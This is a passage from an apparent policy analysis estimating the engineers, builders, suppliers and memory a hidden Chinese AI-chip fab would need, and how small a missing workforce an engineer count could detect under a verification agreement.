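SMIC's record is the best evidence of how long yield learning takes in China. The company has made 7 nm chips since July 2021, according to CSIS. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) dates the first shipments from its second 7 nm-class process, N+2, to 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7 nm process. The paper reports that by October 2024, Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI die on N+2 and its successor, N+3. Even so, CSIS estimated a yield of 20% for early 2025, the figure used in the earlier wafer calculations.

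The *Financial Times* gave a higher estimate in February 2025, citing two anonymous people who said the yield had reached nearly 40%. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this made the production line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources said the newspaper was wrong and the yield was still 20%.

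Two financial firms later gave estimates in between. In May 2025, the Japanese firm Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. But Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that four out of five dies SMIC made for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, missed their targets. That is again a 20% yield, though for a different die.

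SMIC does not publish its yields, so all of these figures come from anonymous sources or analysts. They also don't show whether the yield rose from 20% to 30% during 2025 or the estimators disagree.

CSIS suggests that the *Financial Times*' sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance, which few of Huawei's customers want. If so, both figures could be right, and the higher one would be more relevant to a secret fab because a state could use the slower dies. The difference hardly matters for the smallest target. With dies the size of the 910C's, the fab would need about 65 wafers a month at a 20% yield, 44 at 30% and 33 at 40%.

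SMIC's phone chips also suggest that some of its dies fail for reasons other than random flaws. At the defect density implied by a 20% yield on the large AI dies, about 79% of dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, should work. But CSIS puts the yield of the phone chips at 50% to 70%. Some of the rejected dies may be intact but too slow or power-hungry to sell. Patel and colleagues mention rumours that SMIC's large dies have this problem. A state could still use such dies by running them at a lower speed.

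Even an excellent fab would scrap many dies this large. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives a figure of 0.09 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process. At that density, about 55% of dies the size of the 910C's would work. CSIS says that when Nvidia moved its AI chips to the 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies had no defects.

SMIC's poor yields have causes besides a lack of skill. SemiAnalysis attributes them to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. CSIS adds that SMIC has been short of the machines that inspect and measure wafers, and that its low production has slowed learning. A secret fab with the same shortage couldn't make up for it by hiring more yield engineers, because they would have too few measurements to work with.

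Newer processes may be harder still. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3, according to Epoch AI. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print some layers in several exposures, and SemiAnalysis notes that each added step brings more cost and risk. The earlier wafer estimates for the Ascend 950 used the 910C's defect density, which may be too optimistic. Their packaging assumption looks better, since CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910C chips survived packaging, close to the 70% used in the estimates.

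A small secret fab could not learn the way SMIC did, because it would process too few wafers. CSIS puts SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month before its recent expansion. A fab that started 30 wafers a month would process 1,080 in three years, which is less than two days of SMIC's output. Its crew would therefore have to start with a process that someone else had already gotten to work.

### Copying a working process

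TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the best-documented recent case of a company copying its own process to a new site. It began trial production of 4 nm-class chips in April 2024, and its yields soon matched those of TSMC's fab in Tainan, Taiwan, according to 3DTested's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*. On 23 October, the president of TSMC's American business said the Arizona yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. The fab therefore matched or exceeded the yield of its Taiwanese counterparts within about six months of starting trial production.

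TSMC had good reason to advertise this result and did not disclose the yields. But the fab went on to mass production, and TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese official saying this succeeded on the first try.

TSMC used many more experienced engineers than a small secret fab would have. TrendForce reports that TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments, at least eight times the central estimate for the smallest secret fab. Those engineers could also ask colleagues in Taiwan for help. Engineers in a secret fab could ask former colleagues in a declared fab, but each contact would risk exposing the project.

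The six months also don't include getting the machines ready. TSMC postponed full production from 2024 to 2025, partly because it could not find enough skilled people to install advanced equipment, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). A secret fab might lose as much time before making its first wafer.

Rapidus had no working production line to copy, since IBM had developed its 2 nm process in a research line and never mass-produced chips with it. To stay on schedule, Rapidus needed stable production of SRAM, a type of memory, by the summer of 2026. It still can't make SRAM and is at least months behind, according to Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). Japan has committed more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion) to the company, so a lack of money is probably not the main problem.

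Rapidus says it still plans to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, at least two and a half years after its pilot line started in April 2025 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Its high-end AI chips will not follow until April 2028 or later, at least three years after the pilot line started (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). The company attributes the later date for these chips to customers' growing demands, not to yield, and a secret fab with one chip design would avoid that delay.

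The two cases differ in more than whether there was a line to copy, because Rapidus is also a newer company with a harder process. But they suggest rough estimates for a secret fab. A crew that had run SMIC's process together and had the same models of machine might match SMIC's yield in 6 to 12 months. A crew with a few experienced leaders and many newcomers might take one to two years. A crew that had the documents but nobody who had run the process could easily spend all three years without making a useful number of dies.

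These delays noticeably change the size of the crew only for the largest target. If learning took 6 months and produced no usable dies, the fab would have to start wafers 1.2 times as fast in the remaining time, and the central estimate would rise from 185 engineers to about 200. A 12-month delay would require 1.5 times the original rate and about 220 engineers. A two-year delay would raise the estimate to the earlier figure of about 325.

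### How much experienced engineers help

TSMC sent 1,000 engineers to Arizona, which suggests that documents alone were not enough. It also sends engineers the other way. *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (Wccftech, December 2025) reported that Arizona staff were learning 3 nm and 2 nm production in Taiwan to prepare for pilot manufacturing in 2028. These engineers already work in an advanced fab for the company that wrote the recipes, yet TSMC apparently thinks they need practice on a working line.

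Chinese companies have hired many people with such practice. CSIS cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that Huawei staffed a research centre in Shanghai with veterans of TSMC, Intel, Micron and the equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and ASML. That centre and the guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, which has former ASML engineers, both develop chipmaking machines, so neither shows how quickly hired veterans can raise a fab's yield.

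The memory maker CXMT is a better example because it runs fabs. SemiAnalysis says CXMT has quickly gained on foreign rivals and is now only a couple of years behind them in DDR5, a current type of computer memory. SemiAnalysis credits strong Chinese engineering, engineers poached from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and foreign equipment makers that taught CXMT parts of the process. It's hard to say how much each contributed. CXMT also learned from producing at a scale a secret fab would not have, about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025.

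A state might look for only a few key people abroad. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, describe leaked documents from a Chinese university centre that works for the Communist Party's United Front Work Department. The centre found more than 12,000 chip professionals on LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter, and narrowed them to about 440 ethnic Chinese and then to 11 "leading talents" to recruit. The documents don't show whether any of the 11 moved to China, and at least some of the people profiled worked for a chip design company, not a fab.

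A verifier could use the same public sources to list people who have led a new process to a usable yield, but would miss engineers with no patents or public profiles, and probably many who work in China.

China also has less need to recruit abroad than it did a few years ago. Hua Hong, its second-largest chipmaker, has started 7 nm production and was expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The article calls it plausible that Hua Hong is using SMIC's process. Huawei is also building fabs with its own staff. As these companies get their lines working, more people in China will have the experience a secret crew would need, and a verifier will have to add them to its list.

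Engineers can recover some tacit knowledge by studying a working line. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese fabs often place Chinese machines next to foreign ones and constantly run the same experiments on both to tune the Chinese machine to match. A crew with access to a declared fab could likewise use that fab's measurements as a reference. This would shorten the search for good settings, but someone would still have to work out why the secret fab's wafers came out differently.

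### What AI could take over

Researchers have worked for years on software that could take over some of the data analysis in yield learning. *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) describes a neural network that predicts yield from die positions and wafer test results. It also describes programs that combine fab measurements with test results to find the causes of faults.

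Fab data are often poor. *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) points out that fabs almost never have complete measurements for every step, that sensor faults leave gaps, and that slow changes in the process make old data misleading. Failures can also be too rare to learn from, since only about 2% of dies fail in data from flash memory production. A secret fab with a 20% yield would have plenty of failures to study, but they would come from few wafers, so gaps in the data would do more harm.

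Recent results from AI in working fabs are modest. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2026 industry analysis that links AI in fab operations to 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected applications, and to shorter reviews of process changes. The paper warns against treating throughput, labour productivity and cycle time as the same thing, so these figures don't show that a fab needs fewer engineers. Even if they did, a 5% cut to the central crew would be only about six people.

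Some of the research would be little use to a tiny fab anyway. The DMBSI paper's bottleneck index, for instance, identifies the steps where shorter delays would reduce cycle time most. That helps when thousands of wafers are waiting for machines, but a fab that starts 30 wafers a month has few queues to shorten.

None of these works measures how many engineers a fab could do without, so the best available estimate comes from going through the list of jobs. If AI did most of the data analysis and overnight monitoring, the fab could have two daytime process engineers for each kind of step instead of three, and one round-the-clock process engineering post instead of two. It could also halve the yield team and stop staffing the software team at night. Earlier warnings of worn parts might let it do without a few equipment engineers.

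| People for the smallest target | Central case | With AI doing most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | 37 | 23 |
| Equipment engineers | 33 | 30 |
| Integration engineers | 8 | 5 |
| Yield engineers | 10 | 5 |
| Mask and test engineers | 9 | 7 |
| Software and facilities engineers | 20 | 15 |
| **All engineers** | **117** | **85** |
| Technicians | 80 | 80 |

This would reduce the number of engineers by about a quarter. Excluding software and facilities engineers, who could come from other industries, the number would fall from about 100 to about 70. The same proportional reduction would lower the central estimate for the largest target from 185 to about 135. These figures are judgements, like the original staffing figures. An AI system that could reliably decide on recipe changes by itself would reduce the number further.

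The low case has less room for cuts because it already has only two process engineers for each kind of step, the second largely in case the first falls ill or leaves. AI might reduce the total from 46 engineers to about 40. Going much lower would mean relying on software in place of a missing specialist, even when a machine did something nobody had seen before.

Software can predict that a pump will fail, but somebody still has to replace it. The table therefore leaves the number of technicians unchanged and barely reduces the number of equipment engineers, who handle the difficult repairs.

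AI also can't move wafers through the fab much faster. If a batch takes five weeks, better analysis might cut the time between its test results and the next change from a week to a day. Each round would then take a little over five weeks instead of six, and the crew would get about 30 rounds in three years instead of 26. AI could help more by choosing better experiments, so that the crew learned more from each round.

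AI might also help a less experienced crew. A state with declared fabs could train a model on years of machine settings, test results and repair records. These show some of what experienced engineers did, even where nobody wrote down why. The model would probably be most useful if the secret fab had the same machines and process as the declared ones. A state without an advanced fab would have no such records unless it stole them.

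## The people needed outside the fab

A crew of about 120 engineers can run a small fab only after other people have put up the building, installed the machines and arranged supplies. The accelerator dies the fab makes still need memory and packaging to become AI chips.

Outsiders may outnumber TSMC's own staff at its Arizona site. Wccftech's *TSMC Continues To Fight Criticism For Bringing Foreign Workers* gives TSMC's estimate that the site would need 10,000 workers at full operation, including 4,500 TSMC employees. The other 5,500, about 1.2 for each TSMC employee, would presumably work mostly for suppliers. Many of them would do the same work for any customer, so a secret fab could use such people without telling them anything.

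### Builders

Construction takes the most people. AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona tops out second Phoenix fab* quotes the site's president thanking the nearly 12,000 trade workers who were there each day. Axios reported that 3,000 people worked at the site once its first fab was running, about a quarter as many. TSMC has given a lower daily figure for construction, nearly 10,000.

More people work on a construction site over the whole project than on any one day. NIST's *TSMC Community Impact Report* cites a Greater Phoenix Economic Council estimate that three Arizona fabs will create more than 20,000 "unique accumulated construction jobs" over five years. TrendForce reported that TSMC expected a later $100 billion expansion to create 40,000 construction jobs over four years.

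A secret fab would be far smaller, and there are two rough ways to scale these numbers down. TSMC had about 2.7 builders on site for each of the 4,500 permanent jobs it planned in its first two fabs. The same ratio gives about 530 builders for the smallest secret fab, which has 200 engineers and technicians, and 930 for the largest, which has 350. The other way uses an engineering rule of thumb that the cost of a plant grows with its capacity to the power of 0.6. If labour follows cost, and TSMC's two fabs start 50,000 wafers a month, then:

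builders = 12,000 × (W / 50,000)^0.6

For W = 30, 300 and 3,000 wafer starts a month, this gives about 140, 560 and 2,200 builders. The first number is almost certainly too low, because even the smallest fab needs clean space for one of each type of machine. Peak workforces of about 500, 600 and 1,500 builders seem reasonable for the three targets.

The builders would be gone before most of the production began, but they would still remember the site. TweakTown cites a Citrini Research analysis that credits the Chinese memory maker CXMT with building fabs in 12 months, whereas TSMC took about four years from announcing its first Arizona fab to producing chips in volume.

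Most of the construction workers would not know what they had built. Someone pouring foundations would see an industrial building. Cleanroom builders, who fit the filtered air, pure water and gas lines, would recognise a fab, but they couldn't easily tell whether it was declared or which chips it would make. Patel and colleagues describe a company, Pengjin, that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced fab under American sanctions. Pengjin was officially a start-up making gallium nitride chips, which have nothing to do with AI computing, so it could import nearly all advanced Western machines. A cleanroom builder at Pengjin would have had no reason to doubt the official purpose.

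Builders are still useful to a verifier, who only needs to learn that a cleanroom exists at a site where no fab is listed. An ordinary contractor could reveal that without realising it mattered.

### Engineers who install and service the machines

Installing the machines takes fewer people, but they are harder to find. When TSMC reached this stage in Arizona, it temporarily sent specialists from Taiwan to join the 12,000 workers already on site, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. TSMC did not disclose how many specialists it sent.

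A secret fab would need around 100 outside engineers for some months to install its machines, assuming about 50 types of machine and two installers for each type. Perhaps 20 of them would have to keep coming back for difficult repairs that the fab's own equipment engineers couldn't manage. Both numbers are judgements. A fab with the largest target would need several machines of some types and perhaps twice as many outside engineers.

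In ordinary chipmaking, many of these people work for the companies that made the machines. A secret fab could hardly call on foreign manufacturers, because their engineers would know they were servicing a machine at an undeclared site. Chinese fabs already get less foreign help, because American rules bar US citizens and residents from servicing restricted equipment, but they still depend on foreign companies. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that if the United States blocked sales and service for all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months".

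China's own toolmakers could supply some of the service engineers. Grunewald and Phenicie noted in 2023 that two of them, Naura and AMEC, had made substantial advances in deposition, etching and cleaning machines. Their engineers would be easier to recruit into a secret project than those of a Dutch or Japanese company. A verifier wanting to watch a small group closely could reasonably start with the people who service lithography and inspection machines, for which China has fewer substitutes.

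### Makers of masks, gases, chemicals and wafers

A fab that starts 30 or even 300 wafers a month is a tiny customer. Suppliers that already serve SMIC could fill its orders with their existing staff, and nobody making silicon wafers or cleaning chemicals would need to know where their products ended up. About 35 people might handle the orders and deliveries.

Photomasks are more revealing because each set carries the pattern of a particular chip. An outside mask shop might use about 15 people for the job, since the high estimate for the fab's crew, which included mask-making, had 18 more mask and test engineers than the central estimate. They would see that the pattern belonged to a large AI chip, but if Huawei already sold that chip, the order would look like any other.

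*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed advanced photomasks and photoresists among the products that China could get only from the United States and its allies. Equipment and materials had received only 8% of an early round of Chinese chip subsidies, while fabs had received 65%. China has since put more effort into equipment and materials. A foreign supplier of a material that China still imports could notice a buyer ordering more than its declared fabs could use, but probably not if the secret fab processed only 30 wafers a month.

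The state would also need perhaps ten buyers of its own who knew what the orders were for. With the installers and service engineers, that makes about 180 people. At TSMC's ratio of 1.2 outsiders per employee, the middle target's crew of 215 would need about 260 outsiders. Some of TSMC's 5,500 outsiders probably do work that a secret fab would leave to its own staff or do without.

### Memory

AI chips use a fast, stacked type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has more trouble making than the accelerator dies. According to Epoch AI, HBM supply limits Huawei's production most, and ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* also calls HBM the main bottleneck for advanced Chinese AI chips. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled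 foreign HBM.

CXMT makes most of China's HBM. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Wccftech noted a higher figure from a Korean newspaper, which reported that CXMT planned to use 20% of its output, or about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3.

Few of the resulting chips work. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a newer generation, at 20% to 30%. The market leader, SK Hynix in South Korea, gets around 70%. One of the sources said that CXMT's product performs more like the previous generation. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese chipmakers can't get enough memory, which shows that a company will also accept a very low yield if the shortage is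 bad enough.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much memory a secret fab would need. Suppose CXMT's HBM wafer starts rise steadily through 2026 and, as Epoch AI assumes, a finished chip appears five months after its memory wafer starts. Huawei's 240,000 chips would take 90,000 to 100,000 memory wafers, or about one wafer per 2.5 chips. Since each chip is equivalent to half an H100, the smallest target requires 20,000 chips and about 8,000 memory wafers over three years.

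| Target | Wafer starts per month for accelerator dies | Wafer starts per month for HBM | HBM wafers as a share of CXMT's at the end of 2026 | Share at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 30 | 220 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 H100e | 300 | 2,200 | 7% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 3,000 | 22,000 | 73% | 22% |

A secret project would therefore need about seven memory wafers for every wafer of accelerator dies. If CXMT's yield rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the project would still need between two and three.

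The state probably wouldn't need a second secret factory to make the memory for the two smaller targets. CXMT could supply it from its declared lines, where the people making it would be doing their normal jobs. At six staff per 100 wafer starts, the middle target would occupy about 130 of them. Perhaps ten people would have to know that some of the memory was going to an undeclared user.

The state could also have set memory aside before the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect. These fit the older Ascend 910C, which uses eight per chip. With the earlier packaging yield of 70%, the smallest target would take about 150,000 stacks, or 1.2% of the original stockpile, the middle target would take 12%, and the largest would take more than all of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up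 its share by the end of 2026, so this option is disappearing.

For the largest target, diverting most of CXMT's current HBM output would cause an obvious shortfall in Huawei's production. The state could use ordinary memory instead, as Huawei does in one version of the Ascend 950. That version has the same accelerator dies as the faster one but moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a forecast that the company will start 350,000 wafers a month in total by the end of the year. Huawei intends the slower version for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Prefill involves a lot of computation for each byte moved. Training does too, so it might also tolerate slower memory, though a large run would probably lose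 some efficiency.

The project would need a second secret factory, for memory, only if inspectors track memory as closely as chips and the state insists on using HBM. A memory fab uses most of the same kinds of steps as a logic fab, so the same staffing formula gives about 120, 170 and 625 engineers for the three targets. With the memory fab, the project would need twice as many engineers for the smallest target and more than four times as many for the largest. The additional engineers would also be rarer, since CXMT and the smaller XMC are the only Chinese companies that Epoch AI counts as current HBM suppliers. This may change, because the Chinese government is reportedly pressing CXMT to share its memory technology with XMC and two other companies.

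The stacking may need another site. CXMT planned a separate packaging plant in Shanghai, according to DIGITIMES. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* says that YMTC, another memory maker, is expected to focus on assembling HBM with local partners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* says that assembly could limit China's HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough memory dies.

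So counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may work better than counting engineers. An agreement that covered accelerator dies but not HBM would leave out the part that China finds hardest to make.

### Packaging, testing and design

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Foreign companies have sent chips there for packaging for decades, and Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as firms that built up expertise this way. Commercial packaging plants are large. Amkor, an American company, planned about 2,000 jobs at the one it announced in Arizona in 2023. But the smallest target requires only about 36 packaging attempts per working day, even if 30% fail. The middle target requires 360, and the largest 3,600. Crews of about 40, 80 and 400 might be enough for the three targets, including the people who test the finished chips.

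An ordinary packaging company could package the undeclared dies, but sending them there would be risky. Packaging turns dies into AI chips that can be counted, so an agreement that tracks new chips would probably have inspectors there. The state might prefer a small packaging line of its own. Its engineers and managers would have to know what they were making, but most operators would only see chips that looked like Huawei's. A count of fab engineers would probably miss the packaging engineers, because they are common and usually work outside fabs.

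Chip designers matter least, as long as the fab copies a process for which a chip design already exists. A new AI chip usually takes hundreds of engineers and several years to design. Reusing the Ascend 950's design would take perhaps ten people to hand over the files and fix problems that appear in the new fab. The state could also use Huawei's software, which would matter a lot. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. A secret project with a new chip would have to solve such problems without Huawei's customers having found them first.

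### Three starting points

The state needs more or fewer of these people depending on what it starts with. A new building with new machines requires every group, or about 1,200 people for the middle target, almost half of them builders. Building new also creates the most records outside the state's control, since toolmakers know how many machines they have sold and to whom.

A state could instead put up a new building and move machines into it from elsewhere. Patel and colleagues say that companies can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, and that Huawei was buying up SMIC's equipment for its own network of fabs. The Reuters investigation of the secret lithography project in Shenzhen found that banks regularly auction older, second-hand chipmaking equipment, and that buyers sometimes use chains of intermediary companies, so the seller doesn't know who the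 final user is.

Moving machines saves no construction labour, and it might take another 50 people to disconnect the machines, transport them and get them working again. Engineers who already know those machines could come with them, which should shorten the time to a usable yield. But inspectors can see that a lithography machine is missing by walking through the declared fab it came from. Machines are also much easier to count than engineers, whose numbers fall when people retire.

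Undeclared production inside a declared fab needs no builders or installers, because the machines are already there. Suppliers already deliver, and the staff stay in their declared jobs. Most of them would handle the undeclared wafers like any others. Perhaps 30 people would have to know about the undeclared production: those who schedule production, keep the wafer records and test the dies, along with some managers.

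Inspections strict enough to rule this option out would force a cheater to involve about a thousand more people.

### Who has to know

In the Shenzhen project, recruits had to use their false names even with one another. Reuters also reported that Huawei isolates its chip teams so that they don't know what the others are doing, and that some employees sleep on site during the week and have restricted access to their phones. Such measures can keep people from learning a project's whole purpose, but an experienced process engineer could still recognise a 7 nm-class process.

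The table below counts people as having to know if they could not do their jobs without learning that the fab was undeclared and made AI chips. This group includes nearly everyone who works inside a new secret fab, except about 20 technicians who look after the building. Some people who don't have to know could still guess, especially the installers. The estimates are for 100,000 H100e, assume that memory comes from CXMT's declared lines, and leave out guards, officials and finance staff.

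For a new building with new machines, the smallest target would involve about 950 people, of whom 270 would have to know. The largest would involve nearly 4,000, of whom somewhat under 600 would have to know. The number who have to know grows more slowly than the total because most of the additional people are builders and memory workers.

| People for 100,000 H100e | New building, new machines: must know | Need not know | New building, moved machines: must know | Need not know | Inside a declared fab: must know | Need not know |
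|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew inside the fab | 195 | 20 | 195 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Builders | 20 | 580 | 20 | 580 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine installation and service | 20 | 100 | 30 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Masks and materials | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 10 | 130 | 10 | 130 | 10 | 130 |
| Packaging and testing | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Chip design | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **295** | **930** | **305** | **970** | **70** | **200** |

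## How small a gap a count of engineers could notice

The larger the usual error in the count, the larger a missing crew must be to stand out. The analyst has to guess how many engineers have emigrated, changed careers or dropped out of the records.

### Where the threshold comes from

If there is no secret fab and the analyst has allowed correctly for people who left the industry, the gap between the expected and declared numbers of engineers should average zero, with errors scattering it around that value. Let σ be the standard error, which measures the width of this scatter, and assume the scatter is normally distributed.

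The verifier has to pick an alarm level and ignore any gap below it. A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard errors above its average 5% of the time, so an alarm level of 1.645σ gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. If g engineers really are missing, the measured gap scatters around g instead of zero. For it to fall below the alarm level only 5% of the time, g has to be another 1.645σ higher. The detection threshold is therefore:

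g = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A crew half that size would set off the alarm only half the time.

Suppose a country has 100,000 relevant engineers and the analyst can count them with a standard error of 1%. Then σ is 1,000 people and the threshold is about 3,300. To detect a crew of 800, the analyst would need a standard error of about 240 people, or 0.24%. If we leave out people who could come from other industries, the central estimate for a secret fab is only about 100 missing chip engineers for the smallest target and 165 for the largest. The high estimate for the largest target is about 445.

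| Standard error of the count | Threshold with 100,000 engineers | Threshold with 150,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,500 | 24,700 |
| 1% | 3,300 | 4,900 |
| 0.24% | 790 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 330 | 490 |
| 0.03% | 100 | 150 |

An error of 1% is optimistic, because σ has to cover mistakes in both the expected total and the declared total. If each has an independent standard error of 1,000, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1,400, and the threshold rises to 4,650.

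Averaging three yearly counts would lower the threshold from 3,300 to 1,900 if each year's errors were independent. But some errors, such as using the wrong definition of an engineer, would probably repeat every year, and averaging doesn't reduce those. Comparing the gap from one year to the next would cancel any error that stays the same, but it would reveal only engineers who disappeared between the two counts. More counts also mean more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% a year, a country with no secret fab has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years.

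### How many engineers China has

The most useful figure for China is a forecast by the consultancy JW Insights. It estimated in a 2019–2020 white paper that China would need 744,500 chip workers in 2022, including 264,300 in manufacturing and the rest in design, packaging and testing. If 39% to 50% of the manufacturing workers are engineers, as in the American estimates used earlier, China would need 103,000 to 132,000 manufacturing engineers. The round number of 100,000 is therefore about right for 2022, and 150,000 leaves some room for growth.

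That forecast is about six years old and very broad, since it includes people who make simple chips on decades-old processes. It also estimates how many people the industry would need, at a time when employers couldn't find enough of them.

Li's article for JW Insights gives an actual count for 135 listed chip companies, which had 456,600 employees in 2021, including 266,000 manufacturing staff and 119,200 technical staff. The technical staff presumably include many chip designers, and the count leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei. The manufacturing figure is close to the forecast's, but the two cover different groups of people, so the match means little.

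Far fewer people have run an advanced process. SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity for 7 nm and better is 60,000 wafers a month. At the benchmark fab's ratio of 8.6 employees per 100 wafers, that would take about 5,200 people, including 2,000 to 2,600 engineers. Former employees and the engineers at Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers might bring the total to 10,000, though that is a guess.

A count of those 10,000 with an error of 1% would have a threshold of 330, a tenth of the threshold for the whole industry. It could reveal a crew of 445 but not one of 100. The state could also fill some posts with engineers from older fabs, who would not be in this count.

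### How many change jobs each year

Turnover in Chinese chipmaking is high enough that a small crew leaving for a secret fab would be hard to notice. SMIC reported voluntary turnover of 12.33% in 2024, or about 2,400 people. About 40% of them, roughly 950 people, were over 30 and so old enough to have real experience.

Turnover has been higher in the past. Sixth Tone's *As China Races to Build Chips, Chipmakers Face ‘Serious Brain Drain’* reported that SMIC lost 17% of its employees in 2020, and that almost 70% of those who quit worked in Shanghai or Beijing, where the company has its most advanced plants. It also cited a survey in which 14% of chipmakers' employees quit in the first half of 2021. Li puts attrition across the chip industry at 20.7% in 2021 and 18% in 2022, and says three quarters of those who left had more than five years of experience.

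At SMIC's 2024 rate, about 12,300 of 100,000 engineers would leave their jobs each year, more than 100 times the crew needed for the smallest target. These departures cause no error in the count if the analyst can see where everyone goes.

An analyst who couldn't see where engineers went could still cope with a large number of departures if the rate were steady. If each of 100,000 engineers had an independent 12.33% chance of leaving in a year, the number of departures would have a standard deviation of about 104, for a threshold of about 340. But the rate changes. The fall from 20.7% to 18%, which happened for ordinary economic reasons, is equivalent to 2,700 fewer departures a year among the same number of people.

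SMIC reported 20,223 employees at the end of 2023, more than 2,000 hires in 2024 and 19,186 employees at the end of that year. At least 3,000 people must therefore have left, but voluntary turnover explains only about 2,400 of them. The other 600 may have retired, lost their jobs or reached the end of a contract. This gap at one company in one year isn't suspicious, but it is larger than every estimate of a secret fab's crew.

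### Where the errors come from

Job titles are a poor guide to skills. The Shenzhen Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *深圳市半导体与集成电路产业高端紧缺岗位清单* (2024), a list of scarce jobs in the city's chip industry, states that its job titles are for reference only. The city decides who counts as a scarce specialist based on their pay, as shown by 12 months of tax records, and either their education or their work history. A foreign verifier would probably need similar records.

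Company reports don't settle who counts as an engineer. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* puts 16,113 of the company's 19,952 employees under "operation and production", which combines engineers with machine operators. If 39% of all employees are engineers, SMIC has about 7,800. If everyone with at least a bachelor's degree counts, it has 15,121. The difference of 7,300 at this one company is more than twice the threshold of 3,300 for the whole country. An analyst can avoid much of this error by keeping to one definition, but only if every employer uses it too.

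Engineers who leave fabs for other work pose a different problem, because they keep their skills. Sixth Tone interviewed one who left an advanced production line in Shanghai for a chip design company and a raise of almost 80%. DIGITIMES reported that start-ups lured other process engineers into design in 2021 and 2022. When the phone maker Oppo closed its chip design company, Zeku, its staff scattered too. An analyst who drops former fab engineers from the count won't see a gap if a state recruits them, but keeping them in means tracking people through industries that no chip agreement covers.

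Returnees are another group a state could recruit without leaving a gap. The Hoover Institution (2023) describes how China hired expatriates and, between 1990 and 2014, sent students abroad to study and gain industry experience. An engineer who spent ten years in a Taiwanese or American fab may not be in any Chinese record of chip workers. If that engineer returns and goes straight to a secret fab, nobody would appear to be missing, because the expected total never included them. An analyst could reduce this error by using employment records from the other countries.

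The expected total depends on how many new graduates join fabs, which universities can't say. According to China Daily, more than 70% of the 2024 graduates in chip-related subjects hoped to work in design. Fabs also hire from other subjects. SMIC recruited nearly 1,000 graduates in 2024, mostly from fields such as materials, physics, chemistry and mechanical engineering. Suppose 50,000 people a year graduate with a suitable degree (an invented number). If 10% of them join fabs when the analyst expected 8%, the expected total is too low by 1,000 after one year and by 3,000 after three.

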